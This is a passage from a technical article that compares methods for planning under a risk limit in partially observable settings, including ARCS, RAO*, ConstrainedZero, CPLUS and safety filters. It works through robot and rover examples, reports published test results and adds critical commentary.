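Here C(bₜ, aₜ) is the expected cost of action aₜ at belief bₜ. Dividing by γ adjusts for the lower weight of later costs. Suppose γ is 1 and the rover's belief gives a tunnel a 0.2 chance of being rocky. Driving through it uses 2 of the rover's 5 points, so the rover may later enter another tunnel only if the chance of rocks there is at most 0.3.

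The rover subtracts 2 points whether or not it hits rocks. If it hits them, the actual cost is 10, already twice the limit. The rule therefore permits runs that exceed the limit through bad luck, but not plans that are expected to exceed it. Ho and colleagues present this as a compromise between a limit on the average and a limit on the worst case. Under a worst-case limit of 5, the rover could never enter a tunnel that had any chance of being rocky.

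The method limits expected costs, but Ho and colleagues suggest that limits on probability would benefit from the same treatment. The calculation changes slightly because the probability of failing at least once is not the sum of the failure probabilities at each step, as Ono, Pavone and colleagues point out in *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration*. If the limit is Δ and the next action fails with probability r, the recursion for execution risk gives a limit of (Δ − r)/(1 − r) for the rest of the mission if the robot survives. With Δ = 0.05 and r = 0.03, the remaining limit is 0.0206. The risk budget of Huang and colleagues would leave 0.02, which is slightly stricter.

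Ho and colleagues prove three results about the new problem. One is that if any policy meets the constraint, at least one optimal policy needs no randomness. Every action a randomized policy might choose must lead only to beliefs that meet the constraint, so the planner can always take the one with the highest expected reward. In the floor-patch example, the limit would forbid crossing after an "unsafe" reading, even if the policy crossed only when the die came up six.

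The second result is that Bellman's principle holds again if the planner treats the belief and the remaining budget together as the state. Two rovers with the same belief and the same budget can follow the same policy, whatever happened to them earlier. The third result is that repeated step-by-step improvement converges to the best achievable reward, given suitable starting values.

### What the stricter limit costs

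Ho and colleagues wrote a planner called ARCS for the new problem and compared it with several planners for ordinary constrained POMDPs. These included CGCP, which finds near-optimal policies for a limit that applies only at the start, and a version of CGCP that replans after every step. The test problems included the simplified tunnel example, a larger tunnel problem, a constrained tiger problem, and three sizes of RockSample, in which a rover decides which rocks are worth sampling. "Over budget" is the share of runs in which d fell below zero.

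| Problem | CGCP: reward | CGCP: over budget | With replanning: reward | With replanning: over budget | ARCS: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified tunnels | 12.00 | 51% | 6.12 | 0% | 10.00 |
| Tiger | −1.69 | 75% | −2.98 | 14% | −5.75 |
| RockSample, small | 10.43 | 51% | 1.68 | 78% | 6.52 |
| RockSample, medium | 11.98 | 41% | 9.64 | 18% | 11.77 |
| RockSample, large | 10.78 | 36% | 11.17 | 20% | 6.61 |
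| Larger tunnels | 1.61 | 50% | 1.22 | 31% | 1.03 |

ARCS never went over budget. Ho and colleagues conclude from CGCP's high rates that self-destruction is common and not peculiar to one example. The rates measure how often CGCP broke the stricter rule, which it wasn't designed to follow. They don't show that it broke the limit it was given, since its average cost was below, at or close to that limit on every problem.

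The larger tunnel problem has a third tunnel, C. CGCP went through tunnel A 51% of the time even when it had observed rocks there. ARCS never used A, and chose between B and C according to what it observed in B.

The reward of ARCS was within 2% of CGCP's on medium RockSample, but 36% to 39% lower on the larger tunnels and on small and large RockSample. Ho and colleagues call its rewards generally competitive, which seems generous. Part of the gap could come from a less efficient search. To check this, they raised the limit to 1,000, too high to restrict anything. ARCS then matched an unconstrained planner on the larger tunnels and small RockSample, which suggests that the stricter limit caused the losses there. On medium RockSample, it found a policy worth only 14.9 in 300 seconds, compared with 23.9 for the unconstrained planner. They didn't run this check on large RockSample, so the cause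 of the loss there is unclear. ARCS may also run forever on some problems without finding a policy that it can prove acceptable.

Replanning was a poor substitute for the stricter limit. It lowered the reward on five of the six problems, and on small RockSample it raised the share of runs over budget from 51% to 78%.

### When looking loses points

In the simplified tunnel problem, the stricter limit makes the rover do worse with a working sensor than with a broken one. If the sensor is broken, the rover's belief that tunnel A is rocky stays at 0.5 and the expected cost of A stays at 5, so the rover may drive through A for an expected reward of 12. If the sensor works, the limit forbids A after a "rocky" reading, and the best permitted policy earns only 10.

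R. A. Blau described this kind of problem in 1974, in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*. In Blau's chance-constrained example, a sample and perfect information both had negative value, and perfect information was worse. Neither result is possible for a planner that only maximises expected reward.

The same effect can occur in the floor patch example. Suppose the patch has a 0.04 chance of being unsafe, and the robot may cross only if the risk under its current belief is at most 0.05. Crossing earns 10 points whether or not the patch is safe, going round earns 0, and looking does not change the score.

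| What the robot learns before deciding | When it may cross | Average points | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Always | 10 | 4% |
| The result of a detector that finds half of all unsafe patches and never raises a false alarm | If there is no alarm | 9.8 | 2% |
| The truth | If the patch is safe | 9.6 | 0% |
| One reading that is right 80% of the time | After a "safe" reading | 7.76 | 0.8% |

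Without looking, the robot meets the limit and always crosses. With the 80% reading, it gets an "unsafe" result 22.4% of the time. The risk is then 0.143, so the robot has to go round, although the patch is safe six times out of seven. The reading therefore has a value of −2.24 points, even though it prevents four failures in five. Perfect information has a value of −0.4 points and the detector −0.2, so perfect information is worse than a sample, as Blau found.

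The planner avoids taking a reading because the problem doesn't reward it for being safer than the limit requires. The objective counts a failed crossing as 10 points, and the constraint treats a risk of 4% like a risk of 0%. If the starting belief already meets the limit, a reading can only take away the permission to cross. With a starting belief that falls short of the limit, such as 0.85, a reading can only help, and here it raises the robot's earnings from 0 to 7.1 points.

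A planner might therefore look carefully at doubtful patches and avoid looking at ones it already rates as safe enough. If it controls its own camera, it could even gain by pointing the camera elsewhere. Standard tests might miss this because the robot would never break its limit.

### The replies to Blau

Charnes and Cooper replied in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in “Stochastic Programming” and Bayesian Decision Analysis* (1975). They split the dilemma into two parts, the negative values and the inferior value of perfect information, and were sceptical about both. They also complained that Blau had hinted at wider objections to chance constraints without developing them.

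Jagannathan's *Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models* (1985) considers a planner who doesn't fully know the probability distribution but can learn about it from a sample. It uses Bayesian methods to derive the value of that sample, first for problems in which the planner can make a correction afterwards and then for chance-constrained problems. For the chance-constrained problems, it uses a utility function that scores the objective and the probabilities together, so the value of information is never negative.

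LaValle objected in *Response to “Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models”* (1987) that maximising this utility is not equivalent to solving the chance-constrained problem. If so, showing that the expected value of information is never negative in the utility problem doesn't refute Blau's example in the chance-constrained one.

Suppose the robot in the floor patch example has a penalty of 200 points for each failure instead of a risk limit. Crossing then has a positive expected value when the risk is below 10/200, or 0.05, so the robot crosses at the same beliefs as before. But crossing without looking is now worth 2 points, because the 4% chance of failure subtracts 8. The detector raises the value to 5.8, the 80% reading to 6.16 and perfect information to 9.6. Although both planners act identically at every belief, these readings increase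 the expected value under the penalty and reduce it under the limit.

The difference comes from how value depends on belief. With the penalty, each extra percentage point of risk subtracts 2 points from the value of crossing. With the limit, the value of crossing stays at 10 up to 5% risk, then drops to 0. A reading shifts the robot's belief toward higher or lower risk. If the belief starts just inside the limit, a shift toward higher risk reduces the value of crossing to 0, while a shift toward lower risk adds nothing to offset that loss.

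In *Response* (1987), Jagannathan disputed LaValle's claim that the utility function must be linear in one of its arguments, offering a counterexample to show that the claim rested on an incorrectly stated result. In *Blau's Dilemma Revisited*, Nau then re-examined equivalence and used one of Jagannathan's numerical examples to illustrate how difficult it is to explain the value of information within chance-constrained programming. I think LaValle was right on the narrow point. A planner with a utility function can make sensible purchases of information, but the planner Blau described doesn't have one.

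### Permission to ignore a reading

Blau's dilemma disappears if the limit applies only at the start. A robot offered a free reading can ignore it and follow any policy that met the limit without it. The robot will then cross in the same cases, earn the same reward and fail equally often, so it still meets the limit. The reading adds options without removing any, so the best option can't become worse.

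*Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) proves a similar condition for a decision-maker who has a range of probability distributions and judges each policy by its lowest expected value. Free information can't hurt if the decision-maker may take the same action whatever the signal, but its value can be negative if the rules forbid this. In the floor patch example, a limit at every belief rules out a policy of always crossing, because the robot may not cross after an "unsafe" reading.

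Being allowed to ignore a reading is also why the rover enters tunnel A, so the two objections are hard to separate. If a designer forbids the robot to ignore a reading that shows danger, the robot has a reason to avoid taking readings that might show it, unless the objective also rewards safety.

A limit at the start doesn't encourage the robot to look either. If the patch has a 0.04 chance of being unsafe and the limit is 0.05, the robot earns 10 points by crossing every time. A reading would add nothing to its score, so the robot would refuse one that deducted even a tenth of a point. It has no incentive to remain ignorant, but it would fail in 4% of runs when a reading with a small deduction could have cut this to 0.8%.

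### Counting the beliefs that are safe enough

The constraint of Zhitnikov and Indelman, which applies a confidence threshold τ to each future belief, lies between these two positions. They argue that a chance constraint at the start ignores how risk is distributed over future beliefs, because it averages the possible courses of events without regard to what the robot would know in each. Their rule has a second parameter, ε, which is the share of future sequences of beliefs that may fall short of τ. The planner has to choose a policy for which

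Pr(every belief in the sequence meets τ) ≥ 1 − ε.

If ε is 0, every belief that can arise has to meet the threshold. A larger ε permits exceptions.

Two robots reach the patch that has a 0.04 chance of being unsafe. The first crosses without checking it, while the second learns whether it is safe and crosses either way. Both have an execution risk of 0.04, so a limit of 0.05 at the start permits both. With τ = 0.95 and ε = 0, Zhitnikov and Indelman's rule permits the first but forbids the second, because the second has a 4% chance of stepping onto a patch it knows to be unsafe.

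Yet the two robots cross the same patches and fail on the same occasions, so someone who cares only about the number of failures has no reason to prefer either. The reason to distinguish them would have to be that acting on known danger is worse than taking an unknown risk of the same average size, or that a robot should avoid a failure when it can. The second reason seems stronger to me, but it supports a duty to use information, and it applies equally to the robot that chose not to look.

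ε determines which of the earlier problems returns. Suppose the robot takes the 80% reading and crosses whatever the result. With τ = 0.95, its belief falls below τ after each "unsafe" reading, which occurs 22.4% of the time. If ε is 0.25, the rule permits this policy, so the reading does no harm, but the robot ignores every warning. If ε is 0.1 and the planner doesn't randomise, the robot has to go round after an "unsafe" reading and again loses 2.24 points by looking.

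The rule also limits how many beliefs fall short, but not how far they fall short. With ε = 0.25, the robot could cross after the same number of bad readings even if each one proved that the floor would collapse. For a single crossing with τ = 0.95 and ε = 0.1, the chance of failure could be as high as 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 14.5%. To cap the failure rate, a designer therefore needs to limit execution risk as well.

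Santana and colleagues apply an ordinary chance constraint from every belief onwards. Zhitnikov and Indelman consider this an improvement on a limit at the start, but they point out that nobody has explained how the required level should change as the mission proceeds. Ho and colleagues offer one answer with their shrinking budget.

Zhitnikov and Indelman's rule has the advantage that a planner can often check it quickly. The planner simulates observation sequences and counts those in which every belief meets the threshold. With 100 sequences and ε = 0.1, it can accept a policy after 90 successes, or reject it after 11 failures, without simulating the rest. With ε = 0, it can reject a policy at the first failure. Zhitnikov and Indelman report that in simulations their planners were much faster than a chance-constrained one and performed the same on collisions.

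The check is exact only for the simulated sequences. If 1% of the possible sequences break the threshold, a sample of 100 will include none of them 37% of the time, and the planner will wrongly conclude that the policy meets ε = 0. Sampling alone therefore can't establish that a policy meets ε = 0.

The threshold on each belief can apply to something other than safety. One version requires that, with probability at least 1 − ε, the robot's observations reduce its uncertainty by a set total amount. If no plan can achieve this, the robot has a reason to stop exploring.

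### Putting a price on failure

A different solution is to include failures in the objective, with a fixed penalty for each one, like the 200 points in the floor-patch example. A planner that maximises this expected reward doesn't face Blau's dilemma. It also has no reason to abandon its plan when it replans, because the penalty is the same before and after each reading. The rover would enter tunnel A after a "rocky" reading only if the extra reward outweighed an expected penalty of 8.

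A limit at the start also implies a penalty for failure, which may be lower than designers expect from a limit that looks strict. In the example where the robot rolled a die after an "unsafe" reading, crossing earned 10 points at a 41% risk, and a planner would be indifferent between crossing and going round only if a failure lost about 24 points. Under the 5% limit, a fall through the floor therefore counted as little more than twice as bad as a successful crossing was good. For the patch that was only 4% likely to be unsafe, the limit didn't restrict the robot, so the implied penalty was zero.

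A penalty and a limit can also be used together. Suppose the limit applies at every belief and the objective includes the original loss of 90 points for a failure. The objective then favors crossing only if the risk is below 0.10, and the limit allows it only if the risk is at most 0.05. For a single crossing, a free reading can hurt only if it might leave the risk between these two values, where the limit forbids a crossing that the robot would otherwise choose. With the 80% reading and a starting risk of 0.04, neither result leaves the risk in that range, because an "unsafe" result raises it to 0.143. The reading is worth 0.96 points. Increasing the penalty so that the 0.10 threshold moves closer to 0.05 narrows the range in which a reading can hurt.

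Some critics have concluded that assigning a cost to violations is better than limiting their probability. In *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* (1981), Hogan, Morris and Thompson compared chance constraints with models that include the cost of correcting a violation. They built on the distinction between mathematical and economic equivalence, under which two models can have the same solution without being equally useful for a practical decision. They argued that much of the usefulness is lost when a planner moves from costs to chance constraints. They also found little evidence that people applied chance constraints with the necessary care, and judged the technique "seriously deficient".

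In *Response to “Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming”*, Charnes and Cooper replied that the critics had analysed an artificial example incorrectly and then used it to condemn the whole method. In *Reply to Professors Charnes and Cooper Concerning Their Response*, Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1984) answered that this was a side issue and did not affect their conclusions.

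The critics who prefer penalties assume that someone can say how large the penalty for a failure should be, but designers often set a limit to avoid having to do that. A penalty also doesn't cap the total risk. Suppose a robot with a 200-point penalty for failure and no sensor faces 25 patches, each with an independent 0.04 chance of being unsafe. Crossing a patch is worth 2 points on average, so the robot crosses all of them, and the chance of at least one failure is 64%.

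## How planners compute under a risk limit

A cap on the total risk of a mission makes the choice at each patch depend on the choices at all the others, so the planner has to compare whole policies. With three possible actions and two possible readings, a three-step policy must specify an action in up to 7 situations, which allows 2,187 different policies. A five-step policy covers up to 31 situations, which allows about 600 trillion. For a mission with no fixed end, no method can solve the problem in every case.

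### What no algorithm can decide

It is *undecidable* whether a POMDP has a policy that keeps the robot safe forever with probability above a given threshold, such as 0.95, meaning no algorithm can answer correctly for every POMDP and every threshold. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) credits the proof to Madani, Hanks and Condon. A chance-constrained POMDP with no fixed end is at least as hard, because the planner must maximise the reward as well as keep within the risk limit. If the mission has a fixed number of steps, a planner can in principle check every policy, although this soon takes too long.

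Chakraborty and colleagues prove that planners can at least restrict their search to simple policies called *finite-state controllers*. Such a controller has a fixed number of internal settings, called nodes, and the current node and latest observation determine the next action and the next node. The counter that solves the tiger problem is an example. By their theorem, if any policy stays safe with probability above a threshold α, some finite-state controller does too.

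The proof starts from the beliefs at which the robot can stay safe forever with certainty, for instance by going round the patch and stopping. Runs that never reach such a belief end in failure with probability 1. A policy that stays safe with probability above α must therefore reach one of these beliefs with probability above α within some finite number of steps. The controller uses a finite amount of memory to copy the policy for that many steps, then switches to a fixed routine that keeps the robot safe. The argument needs a policy whose probability of staying safe is strictly above α, because a policy that only equals α might need unlimited time to reach these beliefs with that probability.

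Checking a controller is also much easier than finding one. A robot on a 12-cell grid with a four-node controller can be in only 48 combinations of cell and node, from which a program can calculate the exact probability of failure. A planner could therefore go through all controllers in order of size and check each one. This search will eventually find an acceptable controller if one exists, but otherwise it will never end, so while it is still running the designer cannot tell whether there is one to find.

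### Learning a controller and then checking it

Chakraborty and colleagues built a faster method called CPLUS, which combines two existing programs. DESPOT is a planner that suggests actions by sampling possible futures, with no guarantee that they are safe. STORM is a *model checker*, a program that calculates the exact probability that a given controller fails. CPLUS repeats the following steps:

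1. Ask DESPOT what to do after a selection of histories.
2. Build a small controller that agrees with these answers and extends them to other histories.
3. Use STORM to calculate the controller's probability of staying safe, and stop if it is above α.
4. Otherwise, take the failing runs that STORM returns, find a history where the controller and DESPOT disagree, and add it to the selection.

In one example, a robot can see only the colour of its cell, and each move works with probability 0.9. DESPOT initially returns "move right", so the first controller always moves right. This takes the robot off the grid within four moves with probability 0.66, but the threshold of 0.7 allows a failure probability of at most 0.3. After one correction, the new controller moves right three times and then goes up and down between two safe cells. It works if all three moves to the right succeed, which has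 probability 0.729.

DESPOT's discounting gives late failures less weight, so the policies it suggests may be unsafe. This doesn't affect the guarantee, because STORM checks the finished controller without a discount. But if DESPOT gives CPLUS no acceptable policy to copy, CPLUS may report failure or never finish, even if an acceptable policy exists.

The tests compared CPLUS with STORM's own planner and with PAYNT, which tries controllers in order of size. Each program had 600 seconds.

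| Problem | Threshold | CPLUS | PAYNT | Best probability found by STORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid holes on a 10 × 10 grid | 0.5 | Solved 2 of 5 | Solved 5 of 5 | 0 |
| Avoid holes on a 20 × 20 grid | 0.5 | Solved 0 of 5 | Solved 4 of 5 | 0 |
| Go right 50 times, then down | 0.99 | 53 nodes, 139 s | No solution | 1.00 |
| Guess the card missing from a deck of five | 0.5 | 118 nodes, 45 s | No solution | 0.85 |
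| Guess the duplicated card in a deck of five | 0.5 | No solution | No solution | 0.51 |

PAYNT did well on the grids, where a controller with a single node was enough, and badly on problems where the controller needed a lot of memory. STORM explored millions of beliefs on the grids but couldn't guarantee safety beyond the point where it stopped exploring. Chakraborty and colleagues recommend running several such programs side by side. The thresholds are low for safety work. The highest was 0.5 on the grids, which are the only problems in the table that are purely about avoiding danger. The 0.99 threshold in the hallway problem is for the probability of reaching a place.

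### RAO*: dropping branches that are already too risky

Most planners avoid the undecidable problem by planning for a limited number of steps. Ayton and Williams point out that under a risk limit, planners can't just keep the action with the highest expected reward at each belief, so they have to track reward and risk together.

RAO*, the algorithm of Santana and colleagues, searches forward from the initial belief. For beliefs it hasn't explored yet, it uses an upper bound on the best achievable reward and a lower bound on the true execution risk. If a branch exceeds the risk limit even when the lower bound is used, no continuation can bring it within the limit, so the planner can drop it.

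The floor patch shows how this saves work. In the version used again here, crossing earns 10 points even if the patch is unsafe, one reading is free and the risk limit is 0.05. The optimistic estimate of later risk is zero. Crossing immediately has a risk of 0.15, so the planner drops it, along with everything the robot might have done afterwards. Taking a reading has no immediate risk, so the planner keeps that branch. Crossing after a "safe" result adds 0.03 to the risk of the whole policy, which leaves 0.02 of the limit. An "unsafe" result has a probability of 0.29, so after one the robot may take a risk of at most 0.02/0.29, or 0.069. Crossing then has a risk of 0.414, so the planner drops that too. The remaining policy crosses only after a "safe" result.

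A risk estimate of zero is always valid, but it is useless for dangers late in the mission. If every route ends at a risky patch 20 steps away, the planner has to search almost to the end before it can drop any plan. It can get a better estimate by assuming that the robot will soon see everything. Suppose a plan leads to a place with only two exits, which are independently unsafe with probabilities 0.2 and 0.1. A robot that could see which exits were safe would fail only if both were unsafe, which has probability 0.02. Under a limit of 0.01, the planner can drop this plan at once. The true risk for a robot without a sensor is at least 0.1, so the estimate is still optimistic. If an estimate were above the true risk, the planner could discard the best permitted policy.

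Santana and colleagues demonstrated RAO* on power supply restoration, where a planner reconnects an electricity network after a fault, and on unsupervised agents that do scientific work. RAO* produces policies that are optimal among deterministic policies with a fixed number of steps. *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (2018) points out the restriction to deterministic policies. This restriction rules out policies that choose an action at random after an "unsafe" reading, but few designers would want those.

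According to Moss and colleagues, RAO* handles only discrete states, actions and observations. A later version, iterative RAO*, also handles continuous movement and several vehicles. *Hybrid Risk-Aware Conditional Planning with Applications in Autonomous Vehicles* describes how this later version works on the road. The planner prepares a library of manoeuvres and an initial policy before the drive, then looks up sequences of manoeuvres as the other vehicles move.

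### ConstrainedZero: learning to predict failure

In a large problem, even a good optimistic estimate leaves too many branches to explore. ConstrainedZero, the method of Moss and colleagues, examines only a sample of possible futures and uses a neural network to estimate what happens after them. It extends BetaZero, an earlier POMDP planner modelled on the game-playing program AlphaZero. For any belief, the network estimates the future reward, suggests which actions to try and predicts the probability of failure.

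The network learns from simulated runs. If a run fails, every step up to the failure becomes an example of a belief that led to failure, and the network learns to predict how often a belief leads to failure. In the LightDark problem, described below, the network receives only the mean and standard deviation of the belief, so it can't distinguish some beliefs that carry very different risks. For example, a robot that is either 5 metres left or 5 metres right of its goal has no chance of being within a metre of it, but a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would give a 16% chance.

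When the robot has to act, it runs a *Monte Carlo tree search*. The search simulates many sequences of actions and observations from the current belief, and spends more simulations on the promising ones. At the end of each simulated sequence, the network supplies the risk p′ of everything still to come. The search then works back to the start. At each step it combines the immediate risk p with the later risk as

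p + (1 − p)p′.

This treats the two failures as independent unless p′ accounts for the robot's survival, as explained in an earlier section. The estimated risk of an action a at a belief b, F(b, a), is the average of the results for that action at that belief.

F is an average over simulations, so it includes the risk of actions that the search tried only to explore. Suppose that, after an "unsafe" reading, the search crosses the floor patch in one simulation out of ten and goes round it in the others. The average risk is 0.041, although the robot would always go round. F can therefore exceed the risk of the policy the robot will follow, especially early in the search.

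### A threshold that moves

A simple rule would allow only actions with F no higher than the target, Δ₀. But if the target is strict or the estimates are too high, no action may pass. ConstrainedZero therefore keeps a separate threshold, Δ(b), for each belief in the search. It starts at Δ₀ and changes after each new risk estimate:

- if F(b, a) is above Δ(b), the threshold rises by η(1 − Δ₀);
- otherwise, it falls by ηΔ₀.

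The step size η sets how fast the threshold moves. With Δ₀ = 0.01, one step up cancels 99 steps down, so the threshold stops drifting when about one estimate in a hundred is above it. That proportion describes the actions the search tries at one belief, not how often the robot fails. Moss and colleagues adapted the rule from a statistical method that is proven to converge, but they acknowledge that planning with approximations may miss the target.

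After each update, ConstrainedZero *clips* the threshold Δ(b) to lie between the lowest and highest estimated risk F among the actions tried at that belief. The planner may then choose only actions whose F is at or below the larger of Δ(b) and the target Δ₀. Suppose the target is 0.01 and the only two actions tried have estimated risks of 0.08 and 0.20. Clipping raises the threshold to 0.08, so the planner may choose the less risky action even though its estimated risk is eight times the target.

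Clipping guarantees that there is always an action to take. However, the target isn't a firm limit, because the working threshold can never be below Δ₀ but can be well above it. The threshold also falls very slowly. In the main tests, η was 0.00001, so each step down was only 0.0000001. If the estimate of 0.08 later dropped to 0.005, the threshold would take about 700,000 checks to fall from 0.08 to 0.01, unless the search tried a new action at that belief, which would reset it. In the meantime, the planner could allow an action with a 7% risk even though a much safer one existed.

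### What the tests found

ConstrainedZero therefore has to be tested to find out whether it meets its target. Moss and colleagues ran it 100 times in simulation on each of three problems. In LightDark, a robot on a line has to stop at the origin, but it can measure its position accurately only near a light some distance away. Stopping in the wrong place is a failure. In the aircraft problem, failure means passing too close to another aircraft. In the third problem, the agent injects carbon dioxide into rock, and any leak is a failure. The target was 1% for the first two problems and 5% for the third.

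| Version | LightDark: failures | LightDark: return | Aircraft: failures | Aircraft: return | Carbon storage: failures | Carbon storage: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConstrainedZero | 1% | 13.07 | 0% | −0.74 | 5% | 2.62 |
| Fixed threshold | 66% | 27.47 | 3% | −1.00 | 69% | 6.18 |
| Tree search without the network | 1% | 1.86 | 32% | 0.00 | 100% | 6.87 |
| Network's suggested action, no search | 1% | 12.88 | 0% | −0.86 | 6% | 2.45 |
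| Lowest predicted failure one step ahead | 80% | 0.05 | 0% | −1.62 | 0% | 0.00 |

The returns don't include a penalty for failure, so versions that fail often can still score well. On LightDark, the fixed-threshold version earned 14.4 points more but failed 65 percentage points more often. It would be preferable only if the penalty for a failure were less than about 22 points, and in the standard LightDark problem the penalty is 100.

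A fixed limit of 1% led to a 66% failure rate, while a limit that can rise led to 1%. Moss and colleagues attribute the difference to the fixed version's inability to respond to the outcomes of its actions. Another possible cause is the selection rule, which multiplies each action's score by 1 if the action passes the threshold and by 0 if it doesn't. If no action passes, every score is 0 and the choice no longer depends on risk. The comparison doesn't include a fixed threshold with a fallback, such as taking the least risky action, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from moving the threshold and how much from clipping.

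One hundred runs are also too few to confirm that a planner meets a 1% failure target. A planner with a true failure rate of 3% would fail at most once in 100 runs about 19% of the time. The evidence is much stronger that ConstrainedZero was far safer than the fixed-threshold version on LightDark and carbon storage, because those differences are large.

Moss and colleagues also compared ConstrainedZero on LightDark with BetaZero, which deducts a penalty for each failure. ConstrainedZero achieved a better combination of return and safety than BetaZero did at any penalty they tried, from 10 to 1,000, and its results varied less. Its main practical advantage is that the designer can set a target failure rate of 1% directly, instead of training a planner for each penalty to see which failure rate results. However, the designer still has to choose the step size η. In a separate test on LightDark,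 larger steps raised the threshold faster and gave higher returns but more failures. The value used in the main tests came from this comparison, so η also needs tuning, though perhaps less than the penalty does.

### Giving safety its own controller

Tree search has to use the same time step for reacting and for planning ahead. Short steps let the robot react quickly, but the search looks only a short time ahead and may miss a detour that would let the robot work out where it is. Long steps allow such detours, but the robot can't react between steps. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova, 2026) replaces the tree search with three controllers that run at different speeds.

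The first controller steers towards the goal as if the robot were at its average estimated position. The second changes this movement as little as possible while ensuring that the robot's uncertainty is expected to shrink. It uses a function, learned in simulation, that scores how far a belief is from being precise enough. The third, a safety filter, corrects any movement that would be too dangerous. In an experiment with a real robot floating on air bearings, the second controller ran 10 times a second and the filter 50 times a second. The robot found its position by bumping into walls.

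The filter represents the belief as a large set of possible positions, called *particles*. If the risk limit between two measurements is δ′, the filter may ignore roughly the fraction δ′ of particles most exposed to danger, but must choose a movement that keeps the rest safe. With 8,000 particles and δ′ = 0.01, the movement must keep 7,921 of them safe.

If there are M intervals between measurements, the robot stays safe throughout with probability at least (1 − δ′)ᴹ. To keep the risk of the whole mission within δ, the designer needs

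(1 − δ′)ᴹ ≥ 1 − δ, so δ′ ≤ 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/M).

For a mission limit of 5% and 50 measurements, δ′ is 0.1025%, close to the 0.1% from an equal split under the union bound. Vahs and colleagues print the formula as δ′ = 1 − δ^(1/M), which appears to be a mistake. It gives δ′ = 5.8%, and 50 intervals at that risk guarantee only a 5% chance of staying safe. Their experiments aren't affected because they set δ′ directly.

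The tests included a version of LightDark in which the best place to measure position is the edge of the danger zone, and a two-dimensional problem in which the robot measures its distance from an antenna. Each method ran 100 times on each problem. "Success" means reaching the goal and staying safe.

| Method | LightDark: stayed safe | LightDark: success | Antenna: stayed safe | Antenna: success |
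|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search (CPFT-DPW), time step 1 | 35% | 35% | not tested | not tested |
| Tree search (CPFT-DPW), time step 0.1 | 79% | 56% | 99% | 0% |
| Goal controller and safety filter | 100% | 51% | 98% | 5% |
| Goal and information controllers, no filter | 3% | 3% | 41% | 40% |
| All three controllers | 100% | 99% | 98% | 95% |

The last three rows show that the robot needed both the filter and the information controller. The comparison with tree search is less informative because the tree-search planners solved a different problem, limiting an expected cost based on the distance to the danger zone, and because Vahs and colleagues didn't test ConstrainedZero.

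The guarantee is also weaker than these results suggest. With δ′ = 0.01, the guaranteed chance of staying safe over 50 intervals is only 60.5%, although the robot did far better. The guarantee also assumes that the filter can always find an acceptable movement and that a new measurement never makes an acceptable belief unacceptable. The second assumption excludes the case of the rover that detects rocks in its tunnel, where a reading reveals that the planned route is dangerous.

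### When no action meets the limit

A robot can reach a belief at which every action breaks the limit. A bad reading may cause this, or the initial belief may be too uncertain for the limit. Looking further ahead makes this less likely, because the planner can avoid places with no safe way out, but no search covers every possibility. When no action meets the limit, the planner needs a fallback, usually to stop, take the least risky action or relax the limit.

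Stopping for safety can leave a robot stuck permanently. In the antenna problem, the robot with the goal controller and the safety filter stayed safe in 98% of runs but succeeded in only 5%, because it was too uncertain of its position to approach the goal. Adding the information controller doesn't always prevent this. In a problem where the robot finds its position by bumping into walls, Vahs and colleagues describe a run in which one bump left the robot with two likely positions. The goal controller kept steering in a direction that the filter blocked, and the robot stood still until time ran out. They therefore monitored the learned uncertainty score. If it didn't improve for one second, the robot moved in whichever direction was expected to provide the most information. This freed the robot in that example, but it doesn't guarantee an escape.

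Stopping isn't always safe. A vehicle that stops on a railway crossing or in a traffic lane remains in danger. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and staying on course is itself risky. In the aircraft tests of Moss and colleagues, the version without the network had a return of exactly 0, meaning it never issued an alert, and it passed too close to the other aircraft in 32% of runs.

The risk of waiting accumulates, so a planner that checks only short intervals can miss it. Suppose a robot is halfway across a weak floor with a risk limit of 5%. Going on carries a 6% risk and turning back 8%. Standing still carries only 0.5% a minute, so a planner that checks one minute at a time will keep the robot where it is. But if help takes 20 minutes to arrive, the total risk of waiting is 9.5%, and going on is the safest choice. A planner can treat stopping as safe only if it has calculated the risk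 until the robot is out of danger.

Taking the least risky action avoids this mistake if the risk estimates are good and cover the rest of the mission. ConstrainedZero's clipping rule does roughly this when every action's estimated risk is above the target. But poor estimates can make the rule useless. When Moss and colleagues used a network to predict failure probabilities one step ahead and chose the action with the lowest, the robot failed in 80% of LightDark runs. On carbon storage the same rule never failed, but its return was 0. A robot that minimises risk may never do its job, so a designer also needs a rule for when normal operation resumes.

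The third option is to relax the limit until some action passes, as RoVLaP does when it can't find a plan for its target. A designer may also do this in advance. In the wall-bumping problem, Vahs and colleagues set the risk limit between measurements to 10% instead of 1%, because otherwise the robot would not have moved from its initial belief. A 10-second run had 50 measurements, so the 10% limit guaranteed only a 0.5% chance of staying safe throughout. In practice, the robot avoided the danger zone in 87% to 97% of runs, depending on the settings.

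If a planner relaxes its risk limit automatically, the operator may still believe that the original limit holds. The planner should therefore record the risk it has accepted and, if there is time, request permission to go above a fixed level. It also helps to find out before deployment if a planner can't meet its limit. CPLUS reports failure at the design stage when it can't produce an acceptable controller, and Chakraborty and colleagues count this as an advantage over planners that may not reveal the lack of a solution until the robot is moving. A reported failure doesn't prove that the limit is impossible to meet, but the designer can still change the sensor, the task or the limit while the robot is safe.

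## Probability limits compared with penalties, tail measures and certainty

If no policy can meet a risk limit, the designer can also replace it with a different kind of rule. A *penalty* deducts points for each failure but sets no maximum risk. A *tail measure* reflects how bad the worst outcomes are as well as how likely they are. A *certainty* requirement allows only policies that fail with probability zero.

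### The price implied by a limit

With a penalty, the planner maximises

expected reward − λ × probability of failure,

where λ is the number of points that a failure loses. A limit also implies a value of λ, namely the rate at which the best achievable reward rises as the designer relaxes the limit. This is the implied penalty of about 24 points in the earlier example of the robot that rolled a die after an "unsafe" reading.

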